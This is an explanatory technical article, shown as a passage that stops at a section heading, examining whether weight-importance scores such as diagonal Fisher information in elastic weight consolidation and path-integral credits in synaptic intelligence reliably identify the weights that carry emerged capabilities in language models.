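# Can importance scores tell redundant weights from weights that carry emerged capabilities?

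## What makes a weight redundant, and what does it mean for a weight to carry a capability?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A modern language model has billions of them. When developers train a finished network further on new material, it often loses abilities it had before. To limit this loss, some methods compute an importance score for every weight, meant to measure how much an ability depends on it. They then freeze the high-scoring weights, or penalise changes to them, so that new learning happens mostly in the low-scoring ones. This works as intended only if the high-scoring weights carry abilities and the network can spare the low-scoring ones. Whether the scores separate the weights this way is unsettled, partly because "carry" and "can spare" each have several meanings.

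### Training and forgetting

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss measures how poorly the model predicts the text. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a probability of 1 means a loss of 0. The gradient has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss changes when only that weight moves slightly. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss (new weight = old weight − step size × gradient entry), then recomputes the gradient and repeats.

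Pretraining applies this procedure to a huge, varied body of text. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a much smaller set of examples from one field, such as medicine. The ordinary fine-tuning loss has no term for the model's earlier abilities, so a step that improves its medical answers can lower the loss even if it ruins the model's ability to program. Researchers call this damage to earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

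In *Parameter Importance-Driven Continual Learning for Foundation Models*, Wang, Zhang and Zheng (2025) trained Llama3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, on eight tasks in a row, including finance, German and mathematical reasoning, with 1,000 examples each. During training, they tested the model on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, because programming ability is particularly easy to destroy. Although one of the eight tasks was about code, they report that two standard remedies for forgetting, penalising changes to important weights and mixing in stored examples from earlier tasks, failed to preserve the model's general abilities.

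Pruning sets chosen weights to zero, usually to make a model smaller or reduce the compute needed to run it. Freezing keeps chosen weights at their current values while the others train. In practice, the training program freezes weights by multiplying the gradient by a mask before every step. The mask has a 1 for each weight that may change and a 0 for each that may not.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original network and trains small added matrices instead. *How to Alleviate Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs Finetuning?* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the adapted matrix as θ₀ + BA, where θ₀ is the original d × d weight matrix, B is d × r, A is r × d, and r is far smaller than d. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Song and colleagues note that LoRA only reduces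 forgetting. Although the original weights stay fixed, the product BA can alter every entry of the matrix that the network computes with.

These methods use importance scores in opposite ways. Wang and colleagues compute scores on data from the new task, then train only the top 0.1% of weights (about eight million in Llama3-8B) and freeze the rest. One version of their score is Fisher information, which estimates how far the model's outputs shift when a weight changes slightly. Song and colleagues compute scores on general text, crediting each weight with a share of the fall in loss during training, and then keep high-scoring weights near their old values. The two methods are consistent because they score weights on different data. A weight is therefore important only relative to the data used to score it. Song and colleagues describe the weights they protect as crucial for general knowledge,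 but they base this on scores computed from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text.

### Emerged capabilities, and whether they emerge

In pretraining, a model learns only to predict the next token. Yet large models can add three-digit numbers, though nobody set this as a separate task. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One example is a benchmark of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on it over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then their scores jumped at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped at 68 billion. Wei's later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, adds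 that the people who train the model never explicitly specify these abilities.

From here on, an emerged capability means an ability that appeared during training or with scale without being a separate training target. The definition doesn't require suddenness, because people dispute whether these abilities appear suddenly.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer takes L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. A benchmark that demands an exact match then reports an accuracy of p^L, while the average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 lowers the number of wrong tokens from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, a straight line. Accuracy over the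 same steps goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. (Independence is false, as they concede, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves.)

They checked this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted token errors instead of exact matches, the jump became a smooth improvement. With a larger test set, they found that even the small models beat chance on exact match, but by too little for the original tests to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, exact match and a multiple-choice scoring rule together accounted for more than 92% of the hand-labelled cases of emergence. The multiple-choice rule gives 1 if the right option got the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

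Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this explanation. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss was already improving at scales where accuracy was still at chance. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where errors can't accumulate over a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that multiple-choice grading is itself a step function, and that LaMDA's jumps disappear under the Brier score, which squares the difference between the model's probabilities and the truth. However, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) applied the Brier score to training checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams and still found the tipping point.

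Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly moved from comparing model sizes to following individual training runs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that on some tasks, runs that differ only in their random seed fall into two clusters, one that succeeds and one that fails, and that increasing scale gradually changes the odds of landing in each. This also held under continuous loss measures. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed small models from the Pythia family (14 to 410 million parameters, ten seeds per size) in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. On a task of repeating a string, the probability of the one correct token stayed very small for a long time and then rose sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, at a different point in each run. Since the answer is a single token, compounding over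 multiple tokens cannot explain the jump. A steady fall in loss could still look like a spike, because probability is an exponential function of the loss, but in the paper's synthetic experiments the loss on individual output tokens also dropped abruptly.

Some recent work still treats these jumps as artefacts of the metric. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) predicts that jumps become gradual under a continuous score, and says that a discontinuity in the continuous score itself would count against it. The survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all, and that nobody can yet say in general which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes inside the model. That seems about right, though the clearest evidence of real jumps comes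 from small models and simple tasks.

Even if the sceptics were right about every case, a model that adds three-digit numbers would still do so with its weights, and fine-tuning could still ruin the addition. We would have to abandon the idea that a set of weights switched on at one moment, but even genuine jumps in capability do not require that. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads (the units of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens each position draws on) gradually took on a copying behaviour, and their combined effect produced a sharp transition.

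The p^L arithmetic also applies when a model forgets. If fine-tuning lowers p from 0.99 to 0.9, accuracy on five-token answers falls from 95% to 59%, so a modest drop in p looks like the loss of an ability. Measuring retention (performance on old abilities after further training) of an emerged capability therefore requires a continuous score as well as the pass rate.

### Senses of "redundant"

A weight is *movable* if a small change to it leaves every tested ability unchanged. It is *removable alone* if setting only that weight to zero harms no tested ability. A group of weights is *removable together* if setting them all to zero at once harms no tested ability. In its simplest form, pruning by score works only if the low-scoring weights are removable together.

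A network may tolerate a small change to a weight but not the weight's removal. For example, a unit might multiply its input by a weight and then apply the logistic function, which squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. With an input of 1 and a weight of 10, the output is 0.99995. Lowering the weight to 9 changes the output to 0.99988, which will rarely matter downstream. But setting the weight to zero drops the output to 0.5, because the function is nearly flat around 10 but not all the way down to 0.

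Weights that can each be removed alone cannot always be removed together. Suppose an ability needs a signal of at least 1, and two weights supply 1 each. Zeroing either weight leaves a signal of 1, but zeroing both leaves no signal, and the ability is lost. An experimenter who tested the removal of each weight separately would find both dispensable. Conversely, some weights can be removed safely only together. For example, two weights of +5 and −5 on the same input cancel out, so deleting both is safe but deleting just one is not.

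Fine-tuning doesn't exactly fit any of the three senses. It deletes no weights, but it moves many low-scoring ones at the same time, some perhaps a long way. A protection method therefore needs its low-scoring weights to be movable together, over whatever distance the new training pushes them, which is a much stronger requirement than for each weight to be movable on its own.

Information theory has terms for the two-copies case. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, distinguish redundant information, which several parts of a system each hold, from synergistic information, which can be read only from the parts jointly. "Redundant" here means backed up, not useless. Redundant information survives damage, while the failure of a single part can destroy synergistic information. They link emergence to synergistic information and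 cite work in which removing highly synergistic attention heads hurt performance on complex tasks disproportionately, compared with removing redundant heads. If emerged capabilities do depend on synergy, changes to a few parts are unusually likely to damage them. However, the measurements cover pairs of whole heads, not individual weights, and each head contains many weights.

### Senses of "carries a capability"

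Barez and colleagues give the standard causal definitions for components of a network. A component is *necessary* for a behaviour if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and *sufficient* if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. No single weight can add numbers, so a workable test of sufficiency for weights is whether the weight belongs to a small set that is sufficient together.

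The repetition experiment tested sufficiency, again for heads. Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it, and this recovered most of the gain. Two heads were necessary, one that attends to the previous token and one that copies. The experiment shows sufficiency only relative to the earlier network, since the rest of that network stayed in place.

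A weight is *specific* to a capability if it serves that capability and no other. Specificity is by far the most demanding of the three, and a necessary weight need not be specific. For example, a language model's embedding weights, which turn tokens into vectors, are collectively necessary for arithmetic because the model can do nothing without them. A score that ranks them high correctly reflects their importance but gives no information about arithmetic in particular.

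In the earlier example, two weights each supply a signal of 1. Each is redundant, because the capability survives if that weight alone is removed. Each also carries the capability, because it belongs to a set of weights that is sufficient for it. A method that sorts weights into "redundant" and "capability-carrying" therefore can't classify these weights correctly until we specify which sense of each term we mean.

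### What the scores would have to do

Take one trained model, one scoring rule, one set of reference data and one emerged capability that the reference data do not single out. Rank the weights by score and draw a cut-off. The question then has these parts:

1. Do the weights above the cut-off include a set that suffices for the capability, given the rest of the network?
2. Can all the weights below the cut-off change together, as far as fine-tuning moves them, without loss of the capability?
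3. Do the scores distinguish weights that serve this capability from weights that nearly everything depends on?

A protection method could succeed on the second part and fail on the third. It would still be useful, but its success would not show that it had found the weights that carry the capability.

This is harder for emerged capabilities than for ordinary tasks because, as Wei points out, researchers have not tested every possible task and so do not know the full range of what has emerged. They cannot collect reference data for an ability they have never looked for. The usual substitute is broad text, but averaging over it can obscure individual abilities. Barez and colleagues note that when models abruptly learn to use long contexts, the overall loss curve shows only a small bump. An importance score based on the same average may reflect a rare ability just as weakly.

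If fine-tuning restrains too many weights, the model learns the new task poorly, a weakness that Wang and colleagues attribute to penalty methods. If it restrains the wrong ones, the model loses an old ability, perhaps one that no test covers. Importance scores can also take a lot of time and storage to compute. According to Song and colleagues, computing Fisher information for GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, takes 22 hours on an A800 processor and 23 gigabytes of storage. That is hard to justify if freezing the same number of weights at random would protect the model equally well. The risk of losing an ability is greater in compression, because pruning deletes the low-scoring weights outright. If both copies of a mechanism score below the cut-off, the pruned model can pass every test its maker ran and still lack the ability that the mechanism supported.

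## What does Fisher information say about a weight?

Statisticians have used Fisher information since the 1920s to measure how much a set of observations reveals about an unknown quantity. Researchers studying forgetting in neural networks used only the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix because it gives one number per weight.

### From a small change to a score

For a given input, a model assigns each possible output y a probability p(y). If we add a small change d to the weights, with one entry per weight, the probabilities become q(y). The usual measure of the gap between the two distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log p(y) − log q(y) over outputs drawn from the original model. It is zero if the probabilities stay the same, and it grows as the changed model puts less probability on outputs that the original produced often.

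For a small d, a Taylor expansion gives

log q(y) ≈ log p(y) + gᵀd + ½ dᵀHd,

where g holds the first derivatives of log p(y) with respect to the weights and H holds the second derivatives. Average this over the model's own outputs. The term gᵀd vanishes, because the probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so gains on some outputs cancel losses on others. For the same reason, the average of −H equals the average of ggᵀ. That leaves

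KL ≈ ½ dᵀFd, where F is the average of ggᵀ.

F is the Fisher information matrix. If only weight i moves, the formula reduces to ½Fᵢᵢdᵢ², so the diagonal entry Fᵢᵢ measures the effect of moving that weight alone. This entry is the weight's importance score. It equals the average squared derivative of log p(y) with respect to the weight, taken over the reference data (the examples used for scoring) and, for each input, over outputs y drawn from the model.

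Suppose a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with probability p = sigmoid(z), where sigmoid is the logistic function and z depends on the weights. The score of a weight w is then p(1 − p) × (dz/dw)². The first factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5, 0.0099 when p is 0.99, and about 0.000001 when p is 0.999999. Other things equal, a weight scores highest when the two answers are equally probable and close to zero when one is almost certain, whichever answer is correct.

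This is a problem for a score meant to find capabilities. A model that has mastered three-digit addition gives the right digit a probability close to 1. On those examples, the weights used for the addition may well score lower than weights that affect the choice between two equally good adjectives.

For a model with eight billion weights, the full matrix would have about 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers keep only the diagonal. Most also replace the outputs drawn from the model with the labels in the data, which for a language model are the actual next tokens. The result is called the *empirical* Fisher. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) calls its diagonal the standard choice for measuring the importance of weights. In the yes-or-no case, if the label is "yes", the empirical version replaces p(1 − p) with (1 − p)². At p = 0.99 the factor is 0.0001 instead of 0.0099, so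 the empirical score shrinks even faster as the model becomes confident and right.

### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known protection method built on this score is elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, derived it from Bayes' rule. Suppose a network learns task A and then task B, from separate data. The log-probability of a setting θ of the weights, given both data sets, is

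log p(θ | A and B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B).

The first term on the right is minus the loss on task B, and the last does not depend on the weights. The middle term therefore contains everything that task A implies about the weights.

Nobody can compute the middle term exactly for a large network. Kirkpatrick and colleagues approximated it with a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) with its centre at θ*, the weights at the end of task A. For the precision of each weight, meaning the inverse of its variance, they used its Fisher value. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, so training on task B now means minimising

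loss on B + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight toward its old value, and it pulls harder on weights with high scores. The constant λ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one, and researchers tune it by trial and error. In the Bayesian interpretation, a low score means that task A's data do little to constrain the weight's value.

The Gaussian step needs the curvature of the loss, and F can approximate that curvature only if the model's probabilities roughly match the data. *Affect and Effect* (2026), a paper on recognising emotions from recordings of brain activity, warns that F can be a poor approximation when noise has kept the model from converging well or when the model does not suit the data.

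Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Each task shuffled the pixels in its own fixed way, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 400 units on three such tasks in turn. With ordinary gradient descent, the network lost its ability to do the first task while learning the second. A uniform penalty, which held all weights equally strongly to their old values, preserved much more of the first task but left too little freedom to learn the second. EWC preserved the first task and still let the network learn the second. Its error rate grew only modestly over longer sequences, while earlier methods had worked reasonably well on at most two shuffles.

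In the second, harder test, the agent played sets of ten Atari games, drawn from 19 that a single-game network can play at human level. Each game's score was capped at 1 point, for human-level play, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC the total stayed below 1, because learning one game ruined the agent's play on the others. With EWC the agent learned several games, and DeepMind (2017) reports that scores rose steadily up to 500 million frames of play. The penalty was not solely responsible, because the agent also had a separate memory of recent play for each game and a few game-specific parameters. The agent still scored lower than ten separately trained networks.

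To find out why, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on a single game and added random noise to its weights. Noise concentrated on the low-scoring weights did less harm than noise spread evenly, whichever game they used. This is direct evidence that the scores contain information about importance. They then confined the noise to changes that, according to F, should not affect the output. This did as much harm as the noise that favoured low-scoring weights. They concluded that their method was over-confident about which weights were unimportant. Those weights could not be moved together without harm, at least not as far as the noise moved them.

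### Five ways to compute F

The 2016 paper doesn't specify how to compute F, and researchers who adopted EWC have used different methods. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compares five of them on two image benchmarks, each split into five tasks of two classes. The networks were small, and van de Ven ran each method 30 times with its best λ.

| How to compute the diagonal of F | Split MNIST accuracy | Split CIFAR-10 accuracy |
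|---|---|---|
| All training examples, all possible classes | 99.12% | 84.91% |
| 500 examples, all possible classes | 98.93% | 84.57% |
| All examples, one class sampled from the model | 99.12% | 83.77% |
| All examples, true label only (empirical) | 99.12% | 83.28% |
| True label only, squared after summing over batches of 128 | 99.11% | 83.38% |
| No EWC | 85.41% | 69.53% |

The batched version is probably the most widely used, because common software returns only the summed gradient of a batch. It is a crude shortcut. If two examples have gradients of +3 and −3, the average of their squares is 9, but the square of their sum is 0. Even so, the batched version matched the ordinary empirical one.

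van de Ven recommends the exact computation, on fewer examples if necessary. The evidence for this is modest. On Split CIFAR-10, the exact version beat the empirical one by 1.6 points, which is about 1.6 standard errors if one treats the runs as independent. By contrast, every version beat having no EWC by about 14 points or more. The exact computation is also out of reach for language models, since it needs a separate gradient for every possible output. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that means 128,000 gradients for each position in the text.

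Li and colleagues reduced the computation even further. Adam, the most common training algorithm, already keeps a running average of squared batch gradients. They used this average in place of the Fisher diagonal in six settings, including continual learning, pruning and model merging, and it performed about as well. If such rough versions of F work as well as careful ones, a protection method's success is weak evidence that its scores have the exact meaning the derivation gives them.

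The choice of version makes a much larger difference to λ. In van de Ven's MNIST runs, the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did, so a value copied from another paper can easily be wrong. Maltoni and Lomonaco (2018), in *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios*, had a related problem when they trained a network to recognise 50 objects that arrived in nine batches. A few weights had Fisher values far above the rest. If the learning rate times λ times a weight's Fisher value exceeds 1, each training step pulls that weight past its old value. But a λ small enough to prevent this leaves weights with middling scores almost free to change. The original form of EWC did not work in their setting, so they had to average the scores across batches and cap them at 0.001.

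### When two copies both score near zero

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, that supply the same evidence. It answers correctly with probability p = sigmoid(z), where z = 10(a + b) − 5. If training has left a = b = 1, then z = 15 and p is only about 0.0000003 below 1. Since z changes by 10 for each unit of a or b, the Fisher value of each weight is 100 × p(1 − p), or about 0.00003.

| Weights | Probability of a correct answer | Fisher value of each remaining weight |
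|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 0.9999997 | 0.00003 |
| a = 0, b = 1 | 0.993 | 0.66 |
| a = 0, b = 0 | 0.007 | – |

Both weights look redundant at first, and either can be removed alone. But removing weight a raises the score of b more than 20,000-fold, and removing b as well destroys the ability.

The full matrix does no better here. All four of its entries equal 0.00003, so the formula ½dᵀFd predicts a KL divergence of 0.00006 for removing both weights. The true value is about 5.0, roughly 80,000 times as large. The formula describes the output distribution close to the current weights, where the sigmoid is almost flat, but removing both weights is a large change. EWC's penalty is also weak as a result. Even with λ = 400, the value Kirkpatrick and colleagues used for Atari, driving both weights to zero would add only 0.012 to the training objective, while the loss on the old question would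 rise from almost zero to 5.

Recomputing F after every change would reveal the danger, because the score of b jumps as soon as a is removed. Someone pruning a network can do this with extra computation, but EWC computes F once, at the end of the old task, and keeps it fixed while the weights change.

Scores also fade this way in real networks. Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, examined the last layer of image classifiers, where the derivative for each class contains the factor (predicted probability − label). When the network is confident and right, this factor is close to zero for every class, so all the layer's weights score low, including those that produced the correct answer. This happens often because EWC usually computes F on the examples the network has just learned.

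Lim and See (2026) report an extreme case in *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging*, which uses a small network to predict battery wear. After training converged, the Fisher values were so close to zero that the EWC penalty was about one ten-thousandth of the ordinary loss. They then computed F at the tenth pass through the data instead, while the gradients were still sizeable. This restored the penalty's effect, but the prediction error was still 3.3 times that of a network trained on all the data at once.

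To fix this, Liu and Chang propose flipping the sign of the logits (the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities) while computing the importance scores. A confident right answer then becomes a confident wrong one, which has a large gradient. In the example with a and b, each weight would score about 100 instead of 0.00003. They report clear gains over ordinary EWC on image classification and on models that handle both images and text.

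*Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning* (Wiest, 2026) traces the problem to a more general cause. The empirical Fisher weights each old example by the squared size of its loss gradient at the output. Examples that the model fits well therefore hardly affect the score, although later training can still ruin the model's performance on them, while corrupted examples with a high loss dominate it. Wiest divides this factor out. On ImageNet-R, an image benchmark, this change alone raised accuracy by 2.00 percentage points over EWC (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). Because the gain is small, faded scores were probably not the main reason for forgetting, at least on that benchmark.

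Without adjustment, Wiest's formula also gives a and b a score of 100 each. In practice, the divisor includes a small constant to prevent division by zero. The squared output gradient in the example is about 10⁻¹³, so almost any constant would be much larger and would push the scores back towards zero.

The drawback of both repairs is that they give high scores to weights that move the raw output even when the probability barely changes. A change in z from 15 to 14 makes no practical difference, yet a penalty built on the repaired score would discourage it. Liu and Chang criticise another score, memory aware synapses, on similar grounds. It measures how strongly each weight affects the size of the raw outputs, so it gives what they call redundant protection to weights behind classes that the network has already ruled out.

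Neither repair can help with an idle backup mechanism. If a weight feeds a unit that is switched off on every reference example, the derivative with respect to that weight is exactly zero, and rescaling the output gradient doesn't change that. The unit may still take over once fine-tuning has damaged the mechanism it backs up.

### Weights that move together

Using only the diagonal of F introduces another error, because it ignores interactions between weights. Suppose the probability of "yes" is sigmoid(a − b), with weights a = b. Then p = 0.5, each weight has a Fisher value of 0.25, and the off-diagonal entries of F are −0.25. Increasing both weights by 1 leaves a − b at zero, so the output does not change. The full matrix correctly estimates the change as zero, because its negative entries cancel the positive ones. The diagonal omits those negative entries, so it gives ½(0.25 + 0.25) =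 0.25.

In this case the diagonal overestimates the damage, and a protection method would only block a harmless change. The diagonal can also underestimate the damage. If a rises by 1 and b falls by 1, the full matrix predicts a KL divergence of 0.5, while the diagonal again predicts 0.25. The true value is 0.43. The shortfall grows with more weights. If a thousand weights all push an output the same way with equal strength, and all shift by the same small amount, the diagonal predicts only a thousandth of the divergence that the full matrix does.

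How much the off-diagonal terms matter depends on how the weights move. If the weights move independently and each is as likely to increase as to decrease, these terms average to zero, and the diagonal gives the right expected increase in loss for small changes. Noise like that which Kirkpatrick and colleagues applied to single weights is therefore a favourable test of the diagonal. Fine-tuning is less favourable, because gradient descent moves many weights together to produce one effect.

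Fuller approximations of F are the obvious remedy. In *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a small diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and computed its whole Fisher matrix. They measured the error of each approximation relative to the size of the full matrix. The diagonal's error was near 1.0 at every noise level, about the same as a matrix of zeros would have. Most of the full matrix lay along a single direction, so they built a penalty on that direction, which takes no more computation than the diagonal penalty. Combining it with rehearsal on generated images of the old tasks more than halved forgetting on ImageNet-1k, a large set of photographs, compared with rehearsal alone or with diagonal EWC.

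The error of 1.0 is less serious than it looks, because millions of tiny off-diagonal entries in a large matrix can outweigh the diagonal in total size without much effect on forgetting. The reduction in forgetting is better evidence. But the mathematical argument for a single dominant direction relies on how diffusion models behave when the image is almost entirely noise, so language models need a richer approximation, such as K-FAC, which approximates the interactions within each layer. Even the exact matrix fails in the example with two copies, so no approximation of it can solve that problem.

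### Dependence on the reference data

F is an average over the reference data, so a weight that affects no output on those examples gets a score of zero. For example, a language model has a separate list of input weights for each token in its vocabulary. If the reference data contain no Georgian text, the input weights for Georgian letters have derivatives of exactly zero. A protection method would then not protect them, even if the model processes Georgian text well.

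Averaging over examples lowers the scores of weights that serve rarely used abilities. If an ability is used in one example in 10,000, weights that serve only this ability have their scores divided by 10,000 in the average. They can easily rank below weights that slightly affect every sentence.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed in their digit experiments that Fisher information depends on the data. They trained a network on two tasks and measured how far the tasks' Fisher matrices overlapped. When the tasks differed only in the order of the pixels in a central square 8 pixels wide, the overlap was high in every layer. When the square was 26 pixels wide and covered most of the image, the overlap was low in the early layers and remained high only near the output. They took this as a sign that the network had set aside separate weights for different tasks. Scoring the network on one task alone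 would therefore have missed many of the early weights that the other task needed.

Broader reference data are the natural solution, and a larger sample of the same data is only a partial substitute. *Affect and Effect* found that the empirical Fisher needed at least about 500 examples to approximate the true one. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), 200 examples were enough for a stable estimate on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Samples of these sizes reduce noise in the average but may not cover every ability. If an ability appears in one example in 1,000, a random sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing no instance of it, and the estimate can still look stable.

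The running average that Li and colleagues reuse from Adam would help in principle, because it draws on whatever the model has recently trained on, including material for abilities nobody has listed. However, it does not remove the dilution, and developers who release a model seldom release the optimizer state that contains this average.

Another option is to score each known ability separately and combine the scores in a way that keeps the high values. Maltoni and Lomonaco discuss a simple case in which averaging roughly halves the score of a weight that is important for one batch but not for the next. Their cap partly makes up for this, because a weight above the cap counts in full even if it is important for only one batch. But scoring only known abilities leaves out any emerged capability that no one has noticed.

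### Rescaling a network without changing it

The score also depends on how a network represents the function it computes. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) considers networks of rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights into such a unit by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 doesn't change the function the network computes, but it makes the derivatives for the incoming weights 10 times smaller and those for the outgoing weights 10 times larger.

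Fisher values contain squared derivatives, so the incoming scores fall 100-fold and the outgoing scores rise 100-fold. If an incoming and an outgoing weight had equal scores before, their scores now differ by a factor of 10,000. A mask that freezes the top 1% of weights could therefore select different weights in two networks that behave identically on every input. The same rescaling is possible in the attention heads of a language model, where two matrices act in sequence with no nonlinear step between them.

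Dinh and colleagues were disputing a different idea, that networks generalise better when the loss around their final weights is flat. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) partly answers them. After an artificial rescaling, the measured sharpness of the loss rose steeply, but further training quickly brought it back down, and the network returned to nearly the same function. Ordinary training may therefore keep networks away from extreme scalings. That makes a 10,000-fold distortion unlikely in practice, but it gives no reason to think that scores in different layers are directly comparable.

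Rescaling does not change the penalty EWC gives to a particular change in the function. An incoming weight has to move 10 times as far to produce the same change, so the squared distance is 100 times larger, but the Fisher value is 100 times smaller. Gradient descent would still take different steps in the two versions. The rescaling argument therefore applies mainly to methods that freeze or prune weights according to their rank by Fisher value. These methods can avoid the problem by ranking weights by Fᵢᵢθᵢ² instead, which does not change under rescaling. Half of this product is the predicted KL divergence from setting the weight to zero. In the example with two copies, where both weights equal 1, the product equals the Fisher value, so it is just as misleadingly small.

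## What does a path integral add, and is it why the method works?

Fisher information is measured at a network's final weights, where a well-learned answer may produce almost no gradient. Another approach is to record, during training, how much each weight's movement lowers the loss. *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) uses this record to protect weights, in a method called synaptic intelligence (SI).

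### Splitting the fall in loss among the weights

If every weight k moves by a small amount δₖ, the loss changes by about Σₖ gₖδₖ, where gₖ is the weight's gradient entry. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives the path integral of the gradient, which equals the final loss minus the initial loss. Each small change is a sum over weights, so the total also splits into one integral per weight:

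ωₖ = −∫ gₖ(t) θₖ′(t) dt.

Here θₖ′(t) is the weight's rate of change at time t. The minus sign makes the credit ωₖ positive if the weight's movement lowered the loss. The credits of all the weights add up to the fall in loss.

Suppose the loss is a² + 4b², so the gradient is (2a, 8b), and training moves the two weights from (4, 2) to (2, 1) and then to (0, 0). For a straight step on a quadratic loss, each weight's exact credit is the distance it moves times the average of its gradients at the two ends. In the first step, the gradient for a falls from 8 to 4 while a moves by 2, so its credit is 6 × 2 = 12.

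| | a | b | Loss | Credit to a | Credit to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 2 | 32 | – | – |
| After step 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| After step 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | | | | 16 | 16 |

Both weights earn 16, but a moved twice as far to earn it. Zenke and colleagues therefore divide each credit by the squared distance Δₖ² between the weight's first and last values:

Ωₖ = ωₖ / (Δₖ² + ξ),

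where the small constant ξ prevents division by zero. Ignoring ξ, a scores 16/16 = 1 and b scores 16/4 = 4. While the network learns its next task, SI adds the penalty c Σₖ Ωₖ(θₖ − θₖ*)², where θₖ* is the weight's value at the end of the old task. With c = 1, the penalty in this example is a² + 4b², which is the old loss exactly. The division sets the strength of each spring so that moving a weight back to its starting point costs as much as its original movement saved.

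For a quadratic loss in which the weights do not interact, Zenke and colleagues show that the score is proportional to the curvature (2 and 8 in the example). But a quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so measuring the curvature at the final weights would give the same result. The path can add information only if the curvature changes along it, and then Zenke and colleagues expect no simple relation between the score and the final curvature.

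The earlier example with two copies, where the probability of a correct answer was sigmoid(10(a + b) − 5), is such a case. Suppose training raised both weights from 0 to 1 at the same pace. The loss would fall from 5.007 to almost zero, and the path integral would attribute about 2.5 of that drop to each weight. With c = 1, the penalty for moving both weights back to zero would be about 5, which matches the actual increase in loss. EWC's penalty for the same change was 0.012.

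Suppose instead that training raised a to 1 before b moved at all. Weight a then gets a score of 5.000 and b gets 0.007, although the finished network is identical. The order of training changes each weight's share of the credit but not the total. A protection method could still work, because it would hold a in place and a alone is enough for the ability. But someone who used the scores to judge what each weight does in the finished network would wrongly conclude that b contributes nothing. An exact path integral identifies the weights whose movement produced the improvement, and these can differ from the weights that the finished network needs.

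SI reduced forgetting considerably. Zenke and colleagues trained a small network on five pairs of handwritten digits in turn. Without the penalty, accuracy on the first two pairs had dropped to chance by the end, but with it accuracy fell only slightly. On ten tasks with shuffled pixels, SI did about as well as EWC. They also trained a larger network on CIFAR-10 and then on five groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes. SI beat unprotected training on every one of these tasks except the last.

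They also compared the credits that weights received on different shuffled tasks. In the second hidden layer, the credits were correlated across tasks without the penalty, but largely uncorrelated when the penalty was used. They took this as a sign that the network was using different weights for each new task. However, a weight's credit is its gradient times its movement, and the penalty keeps the old tasks' important weights from moving. Those weights would therefore receive little credit on a new task even if the network relied on them heavily for that task.

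### Noise in the score

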